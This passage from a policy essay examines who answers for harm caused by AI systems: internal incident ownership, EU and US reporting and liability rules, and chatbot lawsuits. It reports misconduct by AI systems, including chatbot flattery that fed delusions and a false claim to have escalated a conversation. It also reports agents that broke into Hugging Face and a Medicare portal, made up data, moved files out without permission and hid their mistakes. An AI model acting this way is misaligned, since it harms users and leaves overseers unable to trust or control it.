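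Recurrence is the easiest of the five to manipulate. If the pharmacy's chatbot stops giving bad advice about blood-pressure tablets and starts giving it about insulin, the provider can record a new incident and report that the old one never came back. To prevent this, the provider can write down what would count as the same failure before making the correction. For the pharmacy, a sensible definition would be any advice to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor or pharmacist, regardless of the medicine or model version.

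## Who inside the company is responsible?

A chatbot can keep reinforcing users' delusions even when everyone involved does their own job well, because responsibility is divided among them. Support agents read emails like Allan Brooks's but cannot change the model, and the researchers who can change it do not read the support inbox. Product managers decide when to release a new version, and lawyers decide what the company tells people about the old one.

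The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems answerable for the result. He rejected two common answers. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, although a chief executive has probably never heard of the email. The other is to hold everyone responsible together, which gives nobody in particular a reason to act. A company can at least decide in advance who should act.

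### One complaint, followed through

The table shows one workable way for a provider to divide the work if it treats Brooks's first email as an incident. This division is not OpenAI's actual procedure. The *incident owner* is a named member of the safety staff who is responsible for the case until it closes.

| Stage | Who decides | Who does the work | Who gives advice | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
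| Detect | Incident owner | A support agent passes on the email, and analysts search for similar conversations | A psychiatrist | Brooks and the product manager |
| Trace | Incident owner | Researchers replay the conversations with one layer changed | Privacy lawyers | The product manager |
| Contain | Incident owner | Engineers change the system prompt or roll back the model | The product manager and researchers | Senior executives, support staff and deployers |
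| Correct | Head of product, though the head of safety can refuse the release | Researchers retrain the model | Psychiatrists and lawyers | Support staff and deployers |
| Check | Head of safety | Testers who did not work on the correction | A statistician and psychiatrists | The board and Brooks |

People who give advice should not be able to stop the work by staying silent. If the privacy lawyers can delay the replays for a month by not answering an email, they are making the decision, even if the table lists them as advisers.

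Containment and correction have different decision-makers because mistakes in them do different amounts of harm. An unnecessary rollback annoys users for a few days, and engineers can usually undo it, so one person should be able to order it at night without calling a meeting. Retraining changes how the model responds to all users, so the person who decides on it should also have to deal with the side effects.

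Telling Brooks is the step a company is most likely to skip, because nobody inside needs to write to him to finish their own work. But he may be the only person who can tell them whether they have understood the harm.

### The powers an owner needs

In their 2011 guidance on financial models, US bank regulators wrote that effective challenge to a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's safety researchers seem to have had the competence but not much influence. According to Khaleej Times, after OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of heavy ChatGPT use in March 2025, the researchers thought ChatGPT should suggest breaks during very long sessions, but they were unsure how hard to push the product team. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly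 some users had been affected.

A break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it hardly needed strong evidence, although the colleagues had a point. Nobody seems to have had to approve or reject it by a set date. Drug companies in the EU must have a qualified person permanently responsible for monitoring the safety of their medicines. An AI company could similarly make a named person responsible for each unresolved harm and set a date for a decision.

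A deadline also needs a default outcome. If nothing happens when it passes, anyone who wants to leave the product unchanged can get their way by delaying. For example, the provider could decide that a proposed safeguard goes live after 14 days unless the head of product rejects it in writing.

Someone must also be able to block or reverse a release. If the team that had doubts about the GPT-4o update had held a veto, it would probably have delayed the update by a few weeks. The objection to vetoes is that whoever holds one may block too much, because they get the blame for a bad release but little credit for a good one. A time limit helps. The head of safety could block a release for two weeks, after which a board committee would have to extend or lift the block.

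An owner can investigate only what the company lets them see. In early 2025 OpenAI had an investigations team with access to conversations, but Khaleej Times reports that the team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for distress. The owner of a case like Brooks's would need permission to search for similar conversations, subject to privacy rules. They would also need the A/B test results and a record of which model version each person had used.

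### Reaching the board, and objecting safely

A dispute between the heads of product and safety may have to go to the board, so its membership matters. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that sells ChatGPT. Under the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that allowed this structure, the Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding such a director.

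The critics call this overlap a conflict of interest, because the same people must protect the non-profit's mission and consider investors' returns. It also has some advantages, since directors who know the business are harder to mislead. Outside directors depend heavily on what executives choose to report, which is a good reason to let the head of safety take a case to the committee without going through the chief executive.

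Lower-level staff need protection if they object. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). They had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). The researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended its decision, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

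A company may have a good reason to punish a leak, and the punishment may still frighten people who would never leak anything. The fear is likely to be worse if staff do not know what they may tell outsiders, so a company could agree in advance which outside bodies may receive which kinds of information.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models has required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. But the law only requires the channel to accept concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law itself. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about delusions spread over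 thousands of separate conversations would have to rely on the company's goodwill.

### Internal audits and launch reports

Much current thinking about checks inside AI companies goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google. They noticed that outsiders usually audit a system only after its release, when it may already have hurt people, and that outsiders cannot see how the company built it. They proposed an internal audit during development, with five stages:

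1. *Scoping*: the auditors review the intended use and the company's principles, and ask who might be harmed.
2. *Mapping*: they find out who is building the system and who else has a stake in it.
3. *Collecting artefacts*: they gather documents about the data and the model, and note which ones are missing.
4. *Testing*: they try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
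5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and agree with the developers on a plan to reduce the risks.

The documents form a file, an idea Raji and colleagues took partly from the records that makers of medical devices must keep. If someone discovers a harm a year after the release, an investigator can look up which uses the developers considered and who accepted a known risk. For GPT-4o, the third stage should have revealed that no test measured sycophancy.

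Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical systems, so their paper explains how to run an audit but does not show that audits reduce harm. They recognised that internal auditors may share their employer's interests and blind spots, and they wanted internal audits to complement outside ones. To cover unanticipated uses, the auditors would also have to return after the release and examine how people were using the system.

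A company can also document a risk carefully and go ahead anyway. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

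Robinson's criticism applies to every correction loop, since a loop starts with something going wrong, and testing before release cannot remove the need for one. But his argument is stronger when a single failure could be very large. If a model flatters users for a fortnight, the provider can apologise and roll the model back, though the flattery may already have hurt people. The provider cannot undo an attack on another company's computers. The worse the first failure could be, the more the provider should rely on the power to block a release.

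### The team that reads the darkest chats

After release, some of the responsibility falls on people with little power over the product. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the company's general policy on human review and is not a response to the investigation. OpenAI says it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", who can ban accounts. It says it trains ChatGPT to direct users who express suicidal intent to professional help and to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also mentions revoking access when somebody may be planning violence.

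Both the investigation and OpenAI describe the team as small, and its potential workload suggests why it falls behind. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, more than 1.3 million users a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each conversation and read for 35 hours a week would get through 420, so reading just one conversation from each of these users would take over 3,000 full-time reviewers. A small team can read only what software ranks as most urgent, and often only after the conversation has ended.

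The company chooses the size of the team, though. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate ordinary conversations for Project Lily. Moving some of them to urgent cases would shorten the delay, but more strangers would read people's most painful messages, and the reviewers would need training and psychological support.

More reviewers would not be enough if their main power is to close accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI's moderation system flagged violent conversations by a user who later became the suspect in the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Some employees wanted to alert local officials, but OpenAI declined and deactivated the account instead, according to *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The user continued on a second account, which OpenAI discovered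 only after the February 2026 attack.

Nobody can know whether a warning would have prevented the attack. Most people who write violent fantasies never act on them, so reporting every flag would send the police to many harmless people. But closing the account did not stop the use and may have made it harder for OpenAI to see. If one person had been responsible for the case, they could have asked for a search for new accounts and checked whether the model was encouraging such conversations. The employees who disagreed could also have asked someone more senior for a second decision with written reasons.

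### New duties, mostly for runaway models

Several new arrangements in late 2026 concern how companies handle incidents, but most deal with AI agents that exceed their instructions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

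On 16 September OpenAI introduced its framework for reporting *misalignment*, which occurs when an AI system's goals or actions diverge from what people intended. It also disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. All six involved systems still under development.

Wheatley describes the framework as a way for users to report misalignment, while *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*, a Reuters story in Global News, says that OpenAI itself will regularly publish reports of such incidents. Published reports help researchers and other companies, but Brooks needed an address to write to and someone at the company with a duty to read his email.

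In October three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sets out what they ask of a developer:

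- keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and preserve the evidence;
- reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause;
- write an after-action report;
- strengthen the controls before the system starts again.

The last of these is the most demanding, because a company following it would have to make a correction, not just apologise, before restarting.

The practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An event does not count if its main cause is an attack that tricks the agent through hidden instructions. The agencies also define a control near miss and have set up channels for developers to share both kinds of event. To Hoefer, the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed look like a control incident, but Brooks's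 conversations do not, since ChatGPT was talking to a customer, which is what OpenAI had released it to do.

Hoefer raises a difficulty for the company's lawyers. A candid report on what failed, and on what the engineers knew at the time, helps prevent the next incident, but it could also help someone suing the company, so lawyers have a reason to keep it vague. As a partial remedy, the incident owner can write down the sequence of events at once, before anyone starts arguing about blame, and the company can keep legal advice in a separate document. A court might still obtain the first document, so a company that keeps one to learn from its mistakes takes a real legal risk.

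The voluntary commitments in the White House's September 2026 AI accord concern company structure more than individual incidents. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

| Arrangement | What it concerns | Would it cover a harm like Brooks's? |
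|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's human review | Users who plan to harm others | No, because Brooks threatened nobody |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | AI systems that diverge from what people intended | Possibly, but the first six cases all came from systems under development |
| Federal incident practices | Agents that break their operator's limits during training or evaluation | No |
| California's internal channel | Staff concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law | Almost certainly not |
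| White House accord | Safety teams and auditors at six companies | It probably depends on the standards due in January 2027 |

Part of Brooks's case might fit OpenAI's definition of misalignment. ChatGPT told him it had sent his conversation for human review, and presumably nobody at OpenAI intended it to say that. But the weeks of flattery before that are harder to classify, because the company had trained the model partly on what users liked.

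The steps in the federal practices would work just as well for ordinary harm. A provider could keep the evidence, find the cause and keep a feature off until it had improved the safeguards. It would need a different trigger, such as a credible report of serious harm to a user, and it would have to decide how many such reports justify switching off a feature that millions of people use without trouble.

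### A central safety team or safety in every product team?

A central team can compare harms across products, employ specialists such as psychiatrists, and report to someone other than the head of product. But it may know too little about each product, and every release may have to wait for its review. Product teams may stop thinking about safety because another department does it. A central team is also easy to abolish. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after announcing it.

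Safety staff inside a product team learn about problems earlier and can often fix them the same day. But they share a manager, and usually targets, with the people who want to release an update.

OpenAI's experience suggests that which team is responsible matters less than what powers it has. The researchers who wanted break reminders had to persuade a separate product team, while the team that doubted the GPT-4o update worked on ChatGPT's behaviour. Neither group had the final decision, and neither got its way. Two episodes at one company are weak evidence, but they fit the bank regulators' point about influence. A sensible division would let product teams make corrections and give a central team the power to block releases and decide whether a correction has worked.

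Growth targets put pressure on either arrangement. In October 2025, ChatGPT's goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If a correction made the chatbot less flattering and reduced daily users by 1%, the product manager would lose a fifth of the targeted growth, and the harm prevented would not appear in anybody's figures.

Adding safety to the same score helps only a little. If each 1% of user growth earns one point and each 10% rise in harmful replies loses one, a team that gains 5% more users can let harmful replies rise by nearly 50% and still increase its score. A fixed limit on harmful replies, which no amount of growth can offset, avoids this. But the product team must not choose the test for that limit, because it will be tempted to pick an easy one. Too strict a limit can also encourage refusals, so the central team has to measure those as well.

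Managers should be careful about rewarding a team for having few reported harms, because the easiest way to keep the number low is to stop looking for them. They would do better to judge the team on how quickly it finds and corrects harms, including any that an outsider finds first. Under that rule, a support agent who passes on an email like Brooks's helps the product team.

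## Who outside the company is responsible?

Suppose a European hospital buys an AI scribe to write up appointments. Each draft begins with a one-line summary, and nurses start using these summaries to decide which patients to see first when the emergency department is crowded. One evening the scribe leaves out that a man's chest pain spreads down his left arm. The summary reads "mild chest discomfort", so he waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

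| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (provider) | The scribe drops symptoms from some notes | Remove the summary line, or ask hospitals how they use it |
| Hospital (deployer) | Nurses sort patients by the summaries | Test the scribe for this use, or forbid it |
| Nurse (professional user) | How the patient looked, but not how often the scribe drops symptoms | Ask him again about the pain |
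| Patient | How he felt, but not what the summary said | Very little |
| Regulator | Nothing until somebody reports a problem | Warn other hospitals or order a correction |

The supplier could have known that the scribe was unreliable, and the hospital could have known that nurses relied on it. A phone call between them might have prevented the harm. The nurse had less information than either, but she made the last decision, so an inquiry will probably start with her.

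### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects people rather than the machine. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took much of the blame.

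Responsibility was less clear-cut in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so was Uber, because it had asked one person to watch an automatic system for hours, which people do badly.

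Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, describes how American law can encourage companies to blame the people who supervise their AI systems. Companies have long defended themselves by pointing to the injured person's own mistakes, which reduce the damages in most states and rule them out in a few. When a human supervises the system, the company can blame that person too. Licence terms can also limit the supplier's liability and require customers to supervise a system they cannot understand. Tschider wants the law to shift liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, train and test the system.

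There is also a good case for holding users responsible. The nurse was standing in front of the patient, and asking one more question would have taken less effort than any redesign. If only suppliers paid for harm, hospitals would have less reason to train their staff, and suppliers might stop selling useful tools that somebody could misapply. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT, and few people would say that OpenAI should have paid.

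But those lawyers could have looked up the decisions in minutes, while the nurse had a full waiting room and didn't know the scribe's error rate. It helps to ask what most competent people would have done in the same position. In the German mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists. If most trained people would make the same mistake, punishing one of them will do little to prevent others from making it.

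### What the EU's AI Act asks of each

The AI Act assigns duties that apply before anyone is hurt, mostly for *high-risk* systems, such as those for recruiting staff or sorting emergency patients. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose and accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which it could be dangerous. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer suspects a danger, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (*post-market monitoring*), and correct or withdraw the system if it does not comply with the Act.

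Providers must also report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. Article 73, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, also applies the two-day limit to a "widespread infringement" and counts the time from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not look for harm can therefore stay within the deadline, although it may be breaking its duty to monitor. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

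The EU AI Act lists sorting emergency patients as a high-risk use, but not a scribe's note-taking. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. If the hospital's managers approved of sorting patients by the scribe's summaries, the hospital may have become a provider without realising it. If the nurses sorted patients this way on their own initiative, it is less clear that the hospital changed the system's purpose.

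Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, the original supplier then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. This could help with a problem that Punzi and colleagues describe in recruitment, where a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for compliance but may lack the information to prove that it complies.

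However, the supplier owes the hospital none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. It seems reasonable not to make a supplier support a use that it has ruled out. But one sentence in the manual, which the nurses may never read, could release the supplier from telling the hospital how often the scribe drops symptoms.

### Which dates apply

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by then.

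| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and sorting emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |

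The start date for incident reporting on high-risk systems is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for AI in certain regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It is therefore doubtful that anyone has to report under Article 73 yet.

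High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption could discourage suppliers from making thorough corrections, because redesigning an old system to make it safer may bring it under the full rules, while only adding a warning probably won't.

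The EU's new ban on sexual images gives providers a better incentive. It applies even if the provider never intended its system to make such images. The provider breaks the law if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The EU now in effect requires a correction loop for this one kind of harm.

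ChatGPT is not normally a high-risk system, but makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, explicitly including mental health. OpenAI might therefore have to report a case like Allan Brooks's today, although the duty did not exist when his ordeal ended in May 2025.

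The first dispute over this duty concerns a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it at all, because it caused none of the harms in the legal definition of a serious incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the break-in was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

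### Who pays in Europe

The AI Act can lead to fines, but it gives the man with the damaged heart no compensation. He would seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. He would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

The Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers have often been able to escape liability by showing that a defect did not exist when the product left their control. For software, that defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective. A company could therefore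 be liable for flattery that its chatbot learned from users after release.

Several other provisions matter for unanticipated uses:

- Courts consider the *reasonably foreseeable* use of a product, so the patient could argue that any supplier should expect busy nurses to rely on a one-line summary.
- A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- The supplier's liability to the patient does not shrink because somebody else, such as the nurse, also made a mistake. The supplier may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.
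- Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.
- If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The third provision partly removes the moral crumple zone, at least where money is concerned. But the patient's own fault can still reduce his compensation, and the user of a chatbot is often the person harmed.

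A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. It does not matter what the manufacturer's own staff knew. A company would struggle to use this defence for emotional dependence on chatbots, because Weizenbaum observed it in the 1960s.

The start date will also cause arguments, because ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022 but has changed many times. Under the Directive's preamble, substantially modifying a product, whether through an update or continuous learning, counts as putting it on the market again. A major new model released in 2027 should therefore fall under the new rules, but a small change to the system prompt probably would not bring an older product under them.

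### American reporting laws and the harms they miss

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so most reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a *critical safety incident*. Sidhu and colleagues list three kinds besides a model's dangerous deception of its developer, described earlier: theft of or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that store what it has learnt) that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes injury or death. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

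| Law | What the company must report | Deadline | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | No |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | How often it referred users to crisis services | Every year from July 2027 | Yes |

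Most everyday harm to users falls outside the first two laws. When a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, nobody has stolen the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The chatbot was also talking to a customer, as the company intended, though a lawyer might argue that the company had lost control of the model. Fischer and Presta write that none of the recent break-ins by AI agents has clearly met the definition so far. They add that an Illinois law with a 72-hour deadline, also due to take effect in 2027, uses essentially the same definition.

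SB 243, passed in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some uses of ChatGPT. The company must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

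The annual figure on referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, more users may be in distress, or the chatbot may have become better at recognising distress. It may also have started showing helplines to people who don't need them, as ChatGPT did with questions about attention deficit disorder. The figure leaves out everyone whose distress the chatbot missed. A company could make it useful by also checking a sample of conversations and reporting the share of people in crisis who received a referral.

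A broader system would collect reports of harm whatever its cause. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend such reporting and point out that existing authorities could act on many of the problems it reveals without new AI-specific powers. For instance, a consumer-protection agency could already investigate a chatbot that falsely promises to pass on a complaint.

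### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

For now, Americans harmed by chatbots mostly depend on ordinary lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer alleged that the design of Character.AI had made her son harmfully dependent on the chatbot and contributed to his death. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. The defendants argued, among other things, that the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's words.

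In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling was important for later plaintiffs, but the judge did not find that the app had caused the death. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury tested the evidence.

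Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. It also blames his "unforeseeable use" of the product.

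That last argument looks weak. OpenAI was testing its models' answers about suicide before Raine died, so it evidently expected some users to raise the subject. But showing that a use was foreseeable does not prove that the chatbot caused the death or that a safer design would have prevented it. If OpenAI has kept the old model, experts could replay his conversations with GPT-4o and with the retrained model of October 2025. Much safer replies from the newer model would be good evidence that a safer design was possible, though they could not show what Raine would have done.

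In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs, including Allan Brooks, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 the court had combined some of these cases into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asks people to reserve judgement because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point about any lawsuit, and it applies equally to OpenAI's replies. At the time of that update, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused the alleged harms.

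Lawsuits can also uncover internal documents that no regulator has asked for, and a large verdict would give every provider a reason to correct similar faults. But lawsuits take years, and a settlement may keep the most useful evidence secret. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat before it settled, so a lawsuit may change a company's behavior long before any judgment, though its effect is hard to separate from that of bad publicity.

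### Does honesty make a company easier to sue?

A company that fixes a product may seem to admit that the old version was dangerous. To avoid discouraging such fixes, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. They may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

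The protection is narrower in California's state courts, where the ChatGPT cases are. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff wanted to show that a vehicle's maker had switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox after his accident. California's Supreme Court allowed this because the state's rule covers negligence but not *strict liability*, where the plaintiff only has to show a defect. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. Plaintiffs who bring strict-liability claims over GPT-4o may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later changes as evidence.

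The EU takes a middle position. Under the new Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective may consider a recall or similar safety measure, but the release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

These rules protect companies much better when they fix a problem than when they explain it. Several American appeals courts have held that Rule 407 does not cover investigations into what went wrong. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an article acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This was useful to users, parents and other companies, but also to the Raines' lawyers, so the next company with such a finding may decide not to publish it.

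The penalties for concealing an incident can be too small to make companies report it. Suppose that reporting an incident adds $10 million to the damages a company expects to pay. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the state discovers half of all concealed incidents and imposes the maximum penalty for each, concealment costs the company $500,000 on average and saves it $9.5 million overall. The penalty for a discovered incident would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. The real savings are probably smaller, because employees may reveal a cover-up and a jury may punish it.

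The other option is to make reporting less risky, as aviation has done since 1976. Pilots, air-traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A separate law keeps the conclusions of national accident investigators out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can use the factual evidence the investigators collect.

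Hoefer says the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends that AI reporting systems cover near misses and encourage early, candid accounts. Confidential reports of harm to users could go to a body that neither fines companies nor decides lawsuits.

Aviation's confidential reporting system is an imperfect model for AI. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake, so NASA can hide who reported it. If a report describes a chatbot with 900 million weekly users, readers will know which company sent it. Pilots also report partly out of concern for their own safety, whereas a company may see confidentiality mainly as a way to keep embarrassing facts from customers. Secrecy can also deprive victims of the evidence they need. If the report on Brooks's conversations were confidential, OpenAI might learn from it, but he could not find out what had happened to him.

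A sensible compromise would protect a company's analysis of a mistake from disclosure in court, but not the facts. American hospitals already have a similar arrangement: when they send an analysis of a mistake to an approved patient-safety organisation, lawyers usually cannot obtain it, but the patient's medical record remains available. Under such a rule, Brooks could obtain his transcripts, the dates, the model versions and any automatic flags, while the engineers' frank discussion of what they should have done would stay out of court. Companies would be tempted to put inconvenient facts into the protected file, so the law would have to state that attaching a record to a report does not make the record secret.

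Warnings should not have to wait for the full analysis. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. The AI Act allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. This suits both sides, because a short notice of what happened reveals little about who was at fault.

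### Who can correct an open-weight model?

Everything so far assumes that some company can still change the system. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update the copies that people have downloaded. It can publish a better version and describe the old one's faults, but people have to choose to switch. Hospitals were slow to switch even from Epic's original sepsis model, although they had a supplier, a contract and a public study showing that it performed poorly.

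Withdrawing a model after its release can achieve little, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train the model, and urged distributors to stop offering versions without proper safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and users soon put a copy back on the same site.

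Others in the chain can still limit the harm. A hosting site can remove a dangerous version or attach a warning to it, which at least reduces new downloads. Cloud companies can refuse to run it. A business that builds a product on the model can retrain it or filter its output. Unlike the customer of a closed model, the business doesn't have to wait for the developer or worry that the model will suddenly change. If the hospital's scribe used an open-weight model, the scribe's supplier could correct the scribe for every hospital at once.

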